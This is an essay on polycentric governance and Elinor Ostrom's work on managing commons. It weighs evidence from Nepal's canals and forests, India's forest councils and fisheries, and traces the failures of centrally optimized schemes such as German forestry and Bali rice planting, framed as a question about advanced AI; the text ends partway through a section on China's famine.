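# Polycentric power as a safeguard against centralized optimization by advanced AI

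## What polycentric power is and what it is meant to protect

A polycentric system consists of many decision-making bodies that are formally independent but act under shared rules and take one another into account. Each body is a center, meaning it can make its own decisions and carry them out. A center can be a village council, a public agency, a firm or a national government. Scholars first used the idea to describe science, markets and the government of large cities, and later applied it to fisheries, forests and irrigation. Advanced AI raises an old question about such systems in a new form. If several villages draw water from one river, and an AI system could forecast the flow, watch every field and set every gate, who should decide how much water each village gets?

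One answer is to let whoever runs the AI system decide for all of them. That would be centralized optimization, in which one decision-maker chooses actions for a whole system to maximize a stated objective, here perhaps the total harvest. A farmer who uses software to water her own fields is optimizing, but not centrally, because she decides only for her own land. A parliament decides for a whole country, but it usually bargains among many aims without maximizing any of them.

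The river is a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep users away from it, and whatever one village takes is gone for the others. A weather forecast is different, since any number of people can use it without leaving less for others.

### Where the idea came from

Michael Polanyi, a chemist from central Europe who turned to economics and philosophy, developed the idea of polycentricity in reaction to Soviet planning and to Western intellectuals who wanted the state to direct science. The economist Agnès Festré, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Michael Polanyi on Self-Organization and Polycentricity*, traces the idea to a 1941 essay. In that essay, Polanyi contrasted a "corporate order", in which a plan assigns everyone a position, with a "dynamic order", in which the members adjust to one another.

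Polanyi's best illustration is a frame of straight rods fastened at the joints. If you nail the top joint to a wall and hang a weight from the frame, it shifts into a new shape. An engineer who wanted to calculate that shape in one step would have to work out how each rod acts on every other, both directly and through the rods in between. The frame reaches the shape without this calculation because each part responds to the forces on it. Polanyi pointed out that people can copy the procedure on paper by solving for one center while treating the others as fixed, then doing the same for each of the others, and repeating the cycle.

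Nicholas Gruen's *Markets as 'causal spread'* (Club Troppo, 2020) uses the frame to explain how a group can solve a problem that no member understands as a whole. In the discussion below the essay, the economist Paul Frijters asked why the response should be called efficient, since societies also react to pressure and often react badly. Gruen granted that the example does not prove that polycentric arrangements are always better. Frijters's objection seems right. Physics ensures that the frame will settle, but nothing ensures that villages along a river will settle on a division of the water, let alone a good one.

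Polanyi also argued that a single authority can adjust only so many relations among the people below it, while the members of a self-adjusting group all adjust at once. He concluded in 1948 that central direction of an economy was impossible. Because this argument depends on how much one office can handle, better computing bears on it directly. Festré (2019), in *Michael Polanyi's Vision of Economics*, finds that Polanyi strongly supported state action against unemployment, so his argument was not a case against government as such.

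Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) brought the word "polycentric" to the study of government. Reformers of the time saw American metropolitan areas, with their overlapping cities, counties and special districts, as an "organized chaos" and wanted one dominant government for each area, a scheme sometimes known as Gargantua. Their article replying to the reformers, reprinted in full in Vincent Ostrom's *The Meaning of American Federalism* (1991), defines "polycentric" as having many centers of decision-making that are formally independent of each other. To find out whether those centers also work as a system, one has to look at each case and see whether they compete, sign contracts, cooperate and take their disputes to somebody who can settle them. The three scholars refused to judge in advance whether many governments or one would do better.

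Eleven years later Vincent Ostrom (1972), in *Polycentricity*, admitted that the article had seriously neglected Polanyi's emphasis on the general system of rules within which the centers adjust to one another. He also drew a sharper contrast with monocentric systems, in which one office holds the final monopoly on legitimate force. In a polycentric system no office holds that monopoly, and the people who make and enforce rules must themselves obey rules. Aligica and Tarko (2012), in *Polycentricity*, summarize such a system as many centers with limited and autonomous powers under an overarching set of rules.

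### What does not count as polycentric

A polycentric system needs many authorities that can coordinate with one another. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, calls a system merely fragmented if several authorities share responsibility for a place or resource but cannot coordinate to any real degree. Ten villages that open their sluice gates without regard to the villages downstream are fragmented.

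Decentralization also differs from polycentricity, because the central authority can take back the power it delegates. If a ministry hands its water budget to district offices, for example, the next minister can reclaim it. For the same reason, McGinnis does not consider a federal system fully polycentric if every unit sits inside a larger one, up to a single national source of authority.

A polycentric system also needs rules and someone to enforce them. Southern California's water suppliers, for example, pumped from the same underground basins and regularly fought over them. Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors thought the suppliers took these conflicts to the state courts largely to avoid control by a superior decision-maker. A judge rules on the dispute that the parties bring and has little control over them afterward. But someone in this arrangement still has the power to punish, and a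 polycentric system divides and limits that power without eliminating it. Ostrom argued that every political system gives some people more power than others, because someone has to enforce the laws.

### Hardin's argument and Elinor Ostrom's answer

A pasture that anyone may use without rules has many decision-makers but is not polycentric. The ecologist Garrett Hardin begins the best-known argument for outside control, *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), by imagining herders on such a pasture. A herder who adds an animal gets the whole benefit, while the damage from overgrazing comes later and falls on everybody. So each herder keeps adding animals until the pasture fails.

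Elinor Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the Commons*, describes a common formal model of two herders sharing a meadow. The meadow can feed a fixed number of animals, and each herder can either keep to half that number or graze as many as he can sell at a profit. If both hold back, each earns 10. If both graze freely, each earns nothing. If only one holds back, he loses 1 and the other earns 11. Each herder therefore does better by grazing freely, earning 11 instead of 10 if the other holds back and 0 instead of −1 if the other grazes freely. Both graze freely as a result and earn nothing, when each could have earned 10.

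Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", of the kind that already stops people from robbing banks. The political scientist William Ophuls, quoted in *Reflections on the Commons*, went further and wrote in 1973 that the case for a government "with major coercive powers is overwhelming". By 1978 Hardin saw only two solutions, private enterprise and socialism.

Elinor Ostrom, a political economist and Vincent Ostrom's wife, accepted the logic of the game but questioned where it applies. Economists call it a prisoner's dilemma, after two prisoners who cannot change the district attorney's terms. Herders and fishers can often change their own terms by talking, drawing up a contract and paying someone to enforce it. She did not think this always works, because herders may misjudge how many animals the meadow can feed, or their monitoring may break down. But the state and private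 ownership also fail, and some communities had long governed a shared resource through arrangements that were neither.

One of her examples is the inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers worked in the early 1970s. They fought over the good spots, sometimes violently. Members of the local cooperative then spent more than ten years experimenting with a rota. Every September the licensed fishers list all the usable sites, spaced so that one net does not block the next, and draw lots for them. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, while the fish migrate west, and then one site west every day until May, while the fish return east. This gives all the fishers an equal chance at the passing stocks. The rota needs little policing, because a fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there early and will notice anyone who has taken it. The fishers settled the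 few violations at the coffeehouse.

Hardin's 1968 phrase, "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon," fits Alanya fairly well, since the fishers there agreed on rules and enforce them. He and Elinor Ostrom disagreed mainly about who can supply the coercion. She held that the users of a resource can sometimes supply it themselves, and that policymakers should look for ways to help them do it better before assuming that someone else must.

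### Five protections

People who favor many centers of power argue that this arrangement helps people use local knowledge, try different approaches in parallel, contain errors, leave one center for another, and resist abuse. Each of these protections is only a tendency and depends on conditions that a given system may not meet.

Local knowledge means the facts and skills of the people on the spot, some of which are hard to write down. The economist Friedrich Hayek based his case for markets on it. At Alanya, this knowledge took the form of a map of fishing sites. Elinor Ostrom judged that officials could not have listed the sites without posting full-time staff to fish there for an extended period.

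Separate centers can run parallel trials, each trying something different. After the city of Lakewood incorporated in 1954, it and other new cities in Los Angeles County bought services such as police patrols from the county. They could also buy them from a neighboring city or a private firm, or provide them themselves. Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors reported that the county changed its procedures for policing, fire protection and libraries in response. They argued that competition is useful only if information about performance is public, since people learn little from trials whose results they can't compare.

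Errors stay smaller when each center decides only for its own area. If the map of fishing sites at Alanya had been bad, about a hundred fishers would have lost part of a season. If a ministry had imposed one faulty method on every inshore fishery in the country, all of them would have suffered, and people would have had no unaffected fishery nearby to help them see what had gone wrong. The protection is weaker where decisions have spillovers, meaning benefits or harms outside the center's own territory. For example, a city that discharges its sewage downstream of its boundary harms people who can't vote in that city.

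Exit means leaving one center for another, or for independence. In a metropolitan area with many municipalities, a family that dislikes its town's mix of taxes and services can move to the next town, and a council that knows this has a reason to listen. McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentricity in Global Governance*, treats ease of entry, exit and switching as part of what makes a polycentric system work. Exit also protects people from their own center as well as from a distant one. McGinnis lists "local tyrannies" among the failings of communities, and moving away as one of the remedies.

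Resistance to abuse is the claim that other centers can block one that overreaches. Los Angeles built the region's first major aqueduct, then refused to supply neighboring areas unless they joined the city through annexation or merger. According to Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors, this aroused enough opposition to stop any further project that was not based on consent. When southern California later wanted water from the Colorado River, a coalition of cities negotiated the terms and a new joint district built the aqueduct. The check came late and did not restore independence to communities that had already joined Los Angeles.

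These protections have drawbacks. McGinnis warns that organizing many groups takes time and money, and that citizens may not be able to tell which official to blame when a policy fails. That confusion makes it harder to remove an official who has done badly.

### How to tell whether a center is real

The protections disappear if the centers are only formally independent. A short test of independence is whether a center can refuse, has its own revenue and information, and has members who can leave.

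The power to refuse matters most in negotiation. Independent agencies can each veto a proposal they find unacceptable, so any agreement must be tolerable to all of them. In practice, this veto is often weaker. Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors observed that local governments in California pressed one another to agree, often in secret, because they feared the state would otherwise settle the matter. They thought this still left each government more choice than a settlement imposed by the state.

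A center of power also needs money that those it opposes cannot withhold. If a village council depends on a yearly grant from the water ministry, the ministry can cut the next grant after the council votes against its plan.

Information is easier to lose without noticing. Cities that bought services under the Lakewood arrangement kept the right to change suppliers. But the employees answered to the supplier, and Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors warned that city officials might therefore learn less about their own communities and have less control. The villages on the river would run the same risk if the AI system's operator supplied their only forecasts of the river's flow. Each council could still vote against the plan, but it would have no figures of its own to judge it by.

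Whether members can leave in practice depends on what they would have to give up. If a farmer can leave only by selling her land and losing her share of the water, her council knows that she will probably never use her right to exit.

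## Weighing the evidence that local control of shared resources works

The fishers of Alanya governed a shared resource themselves, but one success doesn't show how often such self-government works, or whether a government agency would have done better. To find out, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University screened more than 500 case studies of shared resources. Ostrom first looked for specific rules that successful communities shared. The team found 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about where, when and how they may harvest it, but no specific rules were associated with success everywhere. So she looked instead for broader features that long-lasting arrangements shared and failed ones lacked.

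### Eight design principles

Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) sets out eight of these features, which she called design principles. Alanya fits most of them.

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. At Alanya only licensed fishers enter the draw, and they list the usable sites every September.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more. The boats at Alanya change sites in step with the migration of the fish.
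3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them. Members of the cooperative worked out the rota over ten years of trial and error.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users, and they watch both the harvesting and the state of the resource. Fishers at Alanya keep an eye on one another's boats, but the rota includes no check on the stock of fish.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders. Talk at the coffeehouse was a mild penalty, and violations were too rare to show what a persistent cheat would have faced.
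6. Users have a quick and cheap place nearby to settle disputes. The coffeehouse did this job too.
7. The government accepts that users may make their own rules. Turkish law gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements.
8. If the resource is part of a larger system, its users organize in layers, with small groups inside bigger ones. Alanya's hundred or so fishers managed without layers.

Layers matter more on a large canal network. On the plains of southern Nepal, one water users' association serves 54 village units and more than 5,000 hectares. It has its own three-story office building, where visitors from the food-policy institute IFPRI (2023) met its members. Farmers can evidently govern themselves in groups much larger than a village.

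Alanya's rota shares out the fishing spots without capping the catch. In the Swiss village of Törbel, another of Ostrom's cases, villagers agreed that nobody could graze more cows on the communal meadow than they could care for over the winter, which limits the herd as well as dividing the grass (*Elinor Ostrom and case studies*). Rules that limit total use may be harder to achieve. The economists Jean-Marie Baland and Jean-Philippe Platteau surveyed case studies in 1996 and concluded that communities are good at sharing out a resource but much less successful at conserving it, particularly in complex systems such as forests and fisheries (Baland, Bardhan and colleagues, *Forests to the People*, 2010).

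### Testing the principles

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked Ostrom's eight principles against research published after her book. They scored 91 studies from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Most of the criticism came from nine works that argued mainly from theory, which averaged only 2.33, while the empirical studies averaged between 3.50 and 4.04, depending on their method.

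They then recorded which principles each community met in 77 cases, and whether it managed its resource successfully over the long term. For every principle, the cases that fit Ostrom's theory outnumbered those that did not by at least two to one. The association between meeting a principle and success was statistically significant at the 5 percent level for every principle except nesting, which was significant only at the 10 percent level.

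This is respectable support, but the method probably makes the principles look better than they are. Cox and his co-authors coded clear successes and clear failures but left ambiguous outcomes blank, so communities with middling results dropped out of the comparison. In many cases the same author described both the rules and the results, and someone who has just visited a thriving forest may look harder for good rules. Causation could also run the other way, because a community with a healthy forest can more easily pay a guard and get people to meetings.

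All 77 cases are communities, which is a bigger limitation for anyone choosing between local and central control. The test helps predict which communities will do well, but it doesn't show whether a ministry would have done better in the same place.

### How to read a comparison with central control

Governments rarely choose at random which resources to hand over to local control. Nepal's law lets the government transfer the use of public forests to local user groups, and forests in the middle hills have recovered since these transfers began. But *Stakeholder opinions on scientific forest management policy implementation in Nepal* reports that officials have been reluctant to extend the program to the Terai, the lowland with the country's productive timber. *Knowledge and Perception of Forest Users Towards a Collaborative Forest Management* reported in 2025 that deforestation there continues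 unabated. If the state keeps the forests that loggers most want, a simple national comparison will make villagers look like better managers than they are. The bias can also run the other way, when officials keep the best land and give villagers land already in poor condition. Interpreting such a comparison therefore requires knowing who chose the places and why.

The answer also depends on what a study compares local control with. A village council may do much better than a common that nobody manages but no better than a forest department. Economic Development & Institutions' *Community Forestry Management Mechanisms behind a success story in Nepal* (2021) cites work by Bluffstone and colleagues, who compared Nepal's official community forests with forests that villagers managed informally and found that the official ones did not store more carbon. This suggests that official recognition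 added little to what villagers were already doing. It is hardly evidence against local control, since villagers ran both kinds of forest.

Local control may exist only on paper. In *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital*, Elinor Ostrom recalled going to Nepal in 1989 to evaluate a decentralization program that turned out to be "among the most centralized decentralization programs" in the world. *Does Decentralization Work?* (2005), by Somanathan, Prabhakar and Mehta, notes that the government created many village forest councils in northern India in the late 1990s without the villagers' informed consent. Two protected areas in Nepal, around Everest and Annapurna, have different forms of governance in theory, but *Access to Assets and Influence* (2025) found that they had largely converged in practice.

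Polycentric theory is about autonomy, the power to make and change the rules. A study that sorts places by their official status tests the effect of legal status. One that counts patrols or attendance at meetings measures participation, and people can take part in carrying out rules that somebody else wrote. Fewer studies measure autonomy itself. Bastakoti and Shivakoti (2011) examined it on Nepal's canals and found that farmers generally wrote the rules on the systems they ran, while outside officials wrote most of the rules on the government's systems. That makes irrigation in Nepal a better test of the theory than most.

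### Irrigation in Nepal

Wai Fung Lam (1998) compared farmer-run and government-run canals on their physical condition, crop production and water delivery to the fields farthest from the river. After allowing for environmental differences, he found that the farmer-run canals did significantly better on all three.

Later researchers enlarged the sample to 183 farmer-run and 48 agency-run systems. Ostrom reports that 53 percent of the farmer-run systems could predictably deliver adequate water to the tail end, compared with 11 percent of the agency-run systems. The gap is large, but nearly half the farmer-run systems still fell short.

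The farmers' advantage held up when the team compared canals of similar size. John Ambler of the Ford Foundation, which paid for much of the research, had objected early on that farmers run small canals, which are easier to run, so the team added larger farmer-run systems and smaller agency-run ones. It is harder to correct for failed farmer-run systems that may be missing from the database, and some of the 42-point gap may come from their absence. Ostrom acknowledged that some farmer-run systems had failed totally, and a canal that villagers abandoned decades ago is probably less likely to enter a database than a bad government canal that still has a budget.

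The research also found, surprisingly, that systems with permanent headworks, the structures that divert the river into the canal, performed worse than those with traditional ones that farmers had to keep rebuilding. Ostrom's explanation is that farmers near traditional headworks need the labor of farmers at the tail end to rebuild them, so every year everybody has to meet and agree on who works and who gets water. With headworks of concrete and steel, the farmers at the top no longer need that help, and they can soak their own fields before letting any water past.

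*Popular information*, the Nobel Prize website's summary of Ostrom's work, counts many of Nepal's modern dams as failures for this reason, despite their flawless engineering. Ostrom herself was more careful. Fully lined canals, also a modern improvement, performed well because more water reached the tail end. She thought modern headworks could help too if the builders first learned who already had rights to the water and how the farmers managed it.

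The farmers at the tail end of the system in Nepal kept their formal place in it but lost their influence because nobody needed their work. Any labor-saving technology, including AI, could also take influence away from other people whose cooperation a central authority now depends on.

### Forests in the Indian Himalaya

In the hills of Uttarakhand, in northern India, forests under different management lie side by side. The forest department runs the state forests. Elected village councils, known as van panchayats, run others under a system that dates from the early 1930s. The remaining village commons have no effective manager. *Decentralization for cost-effective conservation* (Somanathan, Prabhakar and Mehta, 2009) concluded that the councils conserve forest no worse than the state, and possibly better, at roughly a tenth of the cost per hectare.

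Their 2005 working paper describes the method. They estimated crown cover, the share of ground under tree crowns, from satellite images and spent three years mapping the boundaries on foot. Then they compared about 270 pairs of strips, each 50 meters wide, on opposite sides of the boundary between a state forest and a council forest. Strips this close together differ little in population or distance to a road.

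The council forests had about 5 percentage points less crown cover than the state forests, but this gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which way the slopes faced and for other small differences. The colonial officials who drew the boundaries had tended to put north-facing slopes, which hold more moisture and grow denser forest, on the state's side. In broadleaved forest, the councils had 1.2 points more cover after adjustment, with a standard error of 2.8. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points worse to 7 points better, so the study rules out a large failure by the councils but does not prove that they did better.

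Forest officials sometimes argue that villagers spare their own forest by cutting wood in the state forest next door. If so, state forests near council forests should be thinner than other state forests. Somanathan and colleagues looked across whole valleys and found no sign of this.

Broadleaved forest managed by the councils had 12 percentage points more crown cover than unmanaged commons in the same villages, but their pine forest had no clear advantage. Local control seems to have protected the trees that villagers had reason to protect. Oaks give them fodder and manure, while the rules forbade them to sell pine timber and made it hard to cut even for their own use.

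Council forests cost much less to administer than state forests, but the size of the gap depends on the year. In 2002–03 state forests cost 862 rupees per hectare and council forests 65, including what the government spent on the councils, a ratio of 13 to 1. State spending had recently jumped, however, and with the state's figure for 1995–96 the ratio falls to about 6 to 1. Both ratios leave out the time that council members spend in meetings, though it would take a great deal of unpaid time to close the gap.

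Baland and colleagues studied the same state with a different method. They sent ecologists to measure 399 patches of forest used by 83 villages. The raw averages showed no difference between council forests and the rest. When they compared patches used by the same village and allowed for terrain, the council forests had about 20 percent less lopping, the cutting of branches for firewood and fodder. The raw averages had hidden this difference because degraded forests were more likely to become council forests. The estimated reduction rose to 28 percent when they also allowed for villagers shifting their cutting from one forest to another. On most other measures, including canopy and regrowth, the forests were roughly alike.

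The two studies support each other, and in both the choice of land made the councils look worse than they were. They also show that local control can begin with outside encouragement. In the sample of Baland and his co-authors, 39 of the 45 councils started only after the forest department had encouraged the villagers.

Both studies describe the councils as they were around the turn of the century. In 2001, the government gave forest officials more power over them. Down To Earth's *Uttarakhand's van panchayats survived the British* describes councils that still function while the state dismantles the policies behind them. IndiaSpend's *How Van Panchayats, Meant To Protect Uttarakhand's Forests, Are Losing Their Relevance* cites a former council head in the village of Meora, who said that meetings had become infrequent and drew five to ten people. The two studies' results may no longer apply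 to councils like Meora's.

### Forests in Nepal and worldwide

Johan Oldekop and colleagues (2019) compared areas of Nepal that were initially similar but where community forestry later spread to different extents. Mandal (2019), in *Community-managed forests reduce deforestation and poverty*, reports that community forestry lowered deforestation by 37 percent in relative terms and poverty by 4.3 percent. Areas with community forestry were also 51 percent more likely to see both improvements, according to the University of Michigan's *Community forest management reduces both deforestation and poverty in Nepal*.

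This is good evidence because it covers a whole country and compares places that started out similar. But researchers can match places only on what they have measured, and commercial demand for lowland timber may be hard to measure fully. Slower deforestation also doesn't guarantee a richer forest, since villagers can keep a forest standing while taking a lot of wood out of it. *The effects of the Nepal community forestry program on biodiversity conservation*, which also matched similar forests, associates the program with higher biodiversity but perhaps lower carbon stocks. The effects on carbon were positive in some parts of the country and negative in others.

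The worldwide record is more mixed. *A global analysis of the social and environmental outcomes of community forests* (Hajjar, Oldekop and colleagues, 2021) drew on 643 cases from 267 studies in 51 countries, according to Hajjar's university, Oregon State. Incomes improved in 68 percent of cases, environmental conditions in 56 percent and people's rights to forest resources in only 34 percent. *Communities often lose out when local forest management is formalized, shows study* (AZoLifeSciences, 2020) reports that 18 percent of the 122 cases with information on all three outcomes showed gains in every one.

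The researchers read that last figure as a sign of trade-offs. But if the three outcomes were independent, all three would improve in about 13 percent of cases (0.68 × 0.56 × 0.34). This is only a rough check, because the percentages come from different sets of cases, but it suggests that success on all three is rare mainly because gains in rights are rare. A formal program can also make rights worse, for instance when official rules ban gathering that villagers had long done without asking permission.

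Counts like these also measure only how often things improved, not by how much. Two other international studies come closer to explaining the results. Tanya Hayes (2006) compared foresters' ratings of 76 legally protected government forests with those of 87 other forests and found no statistical difference in density. In one of the few results that bear on autonomy itself, Ashwini Chhatre and Arun Agrawal (2009) found that larger forests did more for both carbon storage and livelihoods, particularly when local communities had a lot of freedom to make their own rules.

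### Fisheries

Most of the evidence on fisheries concerns co-management, in which fishers and the government manage a fishery together. Nicolás Gutiérrez and colleagues (2011) scored 130 co-managed fisheries on eight outcomes, from community empowerment to increases in fish. Mother Jones' *How to Fish Sustainably* (2011) reports that strong leadership was the best single predictor of success, followed by quotas for individuals or communities, social cohesion and protected areas. Fisheries did best when they had at least eight of the favorable attributes the researchers looked for. According to the University of Washington's account of the study, co-management typically fails without prominent leaders, cohesion and clear incentives, such as a secure share of the catch.

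This evidence is useful to someone setting up a co-managed fishery, but a government can't use it to decide whether to share control at all, because the sample contains no centrally managed fisheries for comparison. Older research has the same gap. Edella Schlager coded 44 groups of inshore fishers for Ostrom's project, and 33 had rules about who could fish where and how. None of the 44 was under government management. The finding on leadership also needs some caution, since people tend to notice leaders in places that have done well.

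Cinner and colleagues (2012) warn that co-management can create new incentives to overfish and deepen existing inequalities. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto (2009), in *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management*, found that a community's fishery was less able to withstand trouble when it lacked links to higher levels of government. This finding fits the seventh and eighth design principles and gives some support to nesting, for which Cox and his co-authors had the weakest statistical evidence.

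### What the randomized trials test

Randomized trials address the problem of selection by randomly choosing which communities get a program. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, 2021) reports on six coordinated trials in Brazil, China, Costa Rica, Liberia, Peru and Uganda. The trials covered 747 communities and dealt with forests, groundwater and polluted surface water. In 400 of the communities, outside organizations or governments trained and paid local people to monitor the resource and report what they saw to their neighbors for at least a year.

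Monitoring modestly reduced overuse and damage, and people knew more about the resource and were more satisfied with it. Purohit, in a brief with the same title, adds that the effects were largest where the problem was worst. Monitoring had no consistent effect on stewardship, meaning people's norms against damaging the resource and their willingness to help protect it, which rose in Liberia and fell in Peru.

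In five of the countries, at least 80 percent of the communities kept up the monitoring in every quarter. Brazil was the exception. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* found that communities were less likely to monitor when their leaders or members had trouble coordinating. The communities that most need help organizing may therefore be the least able to use it.

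These trials offer the clearest evidence on cause and effect in this field, but they test only one part of the fourth design principle. Outsiders designed the program, and the communities without it kept the institutions they already had. A positive result shows that monitoring introduced from outside can bring some benefit. It provides little evidence about what would happen if a ministry took control of a resource or gave it up.

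A field experiment in Colombia comes closer to that question. Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis (2000) had villagers play a game about how much time to spend harvesting from a forest. In five villages, the players could talk to one another between rounds. In five others, an outside rule set the best amount of time, with a one-in-sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty for exceeding it. The players under the outside rule harvested more than those who could talk. Enforcement was weak, as it often is in the countryside, so the experiment is evidence against weakly enforced central rules more than against central rules in general.

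Better cooperation may also fail to help the resource. *Cooperation of the commons* (2021) reports on a randomized trial in Namibia, where a four-year program supported communities in managing their cattle and grazing land together. Eight of thirteen measures of social life and behavior showed large, lasting improvements. But the program had either no effect or a negative effect on the health of the land, the productivity of the cattle and household finances. One possible reason is that the communities could not control grazing because they had no power to keep other herds out.

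### Who gains inside the community

Elite capture happens when the better-off or better-connected members of a community take over its decisions and benefits. Measuring the average condition of a forest can't reveal elite capture. A forest may even grow denser because the council has shut out the poorest families, who used to gather firewood there, and researchers relying on satellite images would count the denser forest as a success.

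This risk also appears in the Indian hills where the councils look so good from above. SES Library's *Parwara Van Panchayat Forest, India* reports that women and lower castes, who make up most of the very poor, are still excluded from the forest council's decisions. Meanwhile, the forest department has been increasing its control. The poor in such a village may answer to both a local elite and a distant agency.

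Central control doesn't solve this by itself. On Nepal's government-run canals, farmers at the head of the canal took the water even though there was no local council for them to capture. A fair comparison would measure who gets the water, wood or fish under each arrangement. The irrigation studies are unusual in having done this, at least between the head and the tail of a canal.

### A grade for each resource

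The evidence that farmers manage irrigation better than government agencies do is moderately strong. The advantage is large, remains after controlling for system size, and has a plausible mechanism. But nearly all of the detailed evidence comes from one country, and nobody randomly assigned canals to farmers or agencies. Where farmers already run a working system, anyone who proposes to take it over should have to show that the replacement will get water to the far end of the canal.

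The strength of the evidence on local control of forests depends on the outcome. There is strong evidence from one region of India that village councils can protect tree cover as well as the state does, for far less money. There is moderate evidence from Nepal that community forestry slows deforestation in the hills, but not that it increases the carbon forests store. The evidence that community forestry strengthens people's rights is poor, and formal programs have often weakened them. A government that wants to strengthen those rights should include access for the poor in the terms when it transfers control of a forest, and check afterward that they have it.

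The evidence that local or shared control of fisheries works better than central control is weak, because the main studies include no centrally managed fisheries for comparison. There is moderate evidence about which co-managed fisheries succeed. A fisheries ministry deciding whether to share control should therefore run trials in places with trusted leaders and secure rights to the catch, and keep some comparable fisheries under its own management.

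## Recognizing how centrally optimized schemes fail

Comparing canals or forests can show that a central manager did worse than local people, but seldom why. Following a single scheme from the plan to the damage helps explain what went wrong. German forestry, rice farming in Bali, grain collection in China and cod fishing off Newfoundland failed in four different ways, and in each case someone could have foreseen the failure.

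### Counting only the timber

The political scientist James Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), traces modern forestry to Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. Officials there were running short of wood, and they valued the crown's forests mainly for the revenue. To find out how much timber a forest held, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot with nails in five colors, one for each size of tree. They put a matching nail in every tree and counted the nails left over to work out how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians then calculated how much wood a standard tree contained, and foresters drew up tables for estimating the yield of a whole forest.

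Next, the foresters began to grow forests that matched the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. For a long time this worked very well. Norway spruce grew fast and sold at a profit, the wood supply recovered, and forestry schools across Europe and the United States taught the German method. Peasants lost the grazing, food and medicines they had relied on from the old mixed forest, none of which were recorded in the tables.

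The timber itself suffered only in the second crop, and one crop could take eighty years to mature. The first spruces had sent their roots down channels left by the old broadleaved trees and fed on the rich soil below. Spruce needles rot slowly and turn the soil acid, so the next generation had shallower roots and poorer ground. The forester Richard Plochmann, whom Scott quotes, put the loss over two or three generations of pure spruce at 20 to 30 percent of production. Pests that specialize in one species multiplied, and storms felled the uniform stands more easily. Foresters put up nest boxes to replace the hollow trees, and schoolchildren tended imported ant colonies, but the foresters kept growing a single species.

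The timber alone showed nothing wrong for most of a century. The tables didn't record the early signs of trouble, such as peasants who could no longer find fodder and needles piling up on the forest floor. When a scheme does very well on its one measure, it is worth asking the people who depended on things it doesn't measure whether they are worse off.

Better computation would not have spared the peasants, because the foresters would only have maximized timber more exactly. The later loss of timber came from ignorance of the soil rather than a bad objective, since the foresters did want a constant supply of wood. They could not have calculated what they needed to know, because nobody had the data and an experiment would have taken as long as the trees took to grow. Some Germans argued for mixed forest at the time, and keeping more of it would have given foresters something to compare the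 spruce with.

### Breaking coordination that planners did not see

Rice farmers in Bali share water that runs down terraced hillsides, and a network of temples sets the dates for planting and flooding their fields. Besides their religious role, the tem

ceremonies help the farmers balance two dangers.

One danger is pests, which multiply if rice is always growing somewhere nearby. If neighboring villages harvest together and then flood their fields, the pests have nowhere to go. In Rethink, the anthropologist Stephen Lansing credits this practice with preventing outbreaks for centuries. Leaving a large enough area fallow at once can hold losses to around 1 percent, while farmers who crop continually can lose half the harvest or more. The other is drought. If too many villages plant together, they all need water at the same time, and those farthest downstream run short.

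Suppose two villages could each harvest 100 tons. If they plant at different times, both have enough water, but pests move back and forth and take 40 tons from each, leaving 120 tons in total. If they plant together, the pests starve, but the downstream village runs short of water and loses 30 tons, leaving 170. As more villages join the same schedule, the water shortage worsens and each new village adds less protection from pests. At some point, splitting into groups that plant at different times produces a larger total harvest.

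Indonesia's Green Revolution program, which promoted new rice varieties and pesticides, encouraged farmers to plant as often as they could. Farmers abandoned the temple calendar, and by the 1980s yields were falling. Lansing suspected a connection, according to the Santa Fe Institute. The National Science Foundation's *SBE Nuggets* reports that the foundation sponsored his research on the temples in 1983, and that he then warned development officials not to ignore the temples. The officials persisted with their plan.

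In 1987 Lansing began working with the ecologist James Kremer on a computer model, which they published in 1993. The model calculates from historical rainfall how much water reaches each group of farmers, and it reduces the group's harvest for water shortages and pest damage. After each simulated year, each group compares its harvest with its neighbors' and copies the planting schedule that did best. The groups start with a jumble of schedules and sort themselves into clusters that plant together, much like the real clusters around the temples, although no group sees the whole river. SFI Press, which reissued the paper, presents the work as a success of bottom-up organization.

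The temple pattern did far better in the simulation than the government's policy. This strongly supports Lansing's explanation, though a simulation is weaker evidence than a field trial, and the result is sensitive to how the model treats pests and farmers' decisions. The farmers were already coordinating extensively, and the planners disrupted that coordination because they did not know what it did, so Bali is not evidence against coordination.

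From the hillsides, one could see that neighboring fields, which used to lie fallow together, were now at different stages of growth. This was a warning sign, because pests could move from one field to the next. More generally, before abolishing a custom that seems pointless, a planner should find out what it leads people to do at the same time.

A computer model helped here, but only after Lansing had learned what the temples did. A model of water and fertilizer alone might well have led to the same advice to plant continually. Lansing had also warned officials years before they had the simulation. The blog post *Ritual as Feedback in Bali* suggests that the Asian Development Bank's officials remained skeptical until they saw it, so the simulation's main use may have been to persuade them of something farmers could already have told them.

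### Collecting grain by old figures

China's famine of 1959–61 killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, nearly all of them in the countryside. By then the government controlled the production and distribution of food. Collectives delivered a quota of grain after the autumn harvest and fed their members from the rest. Peasants could not leave to look for food elsewhere.

Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, found that the countryside as a whole still had enough to eat after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest. About 2,300 calories a day remained for each rural person, almost three times the roughly 800 that they estimate people needed to survive, so the food must have been very unevenly distributed. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in the regions that produced more grain per person.

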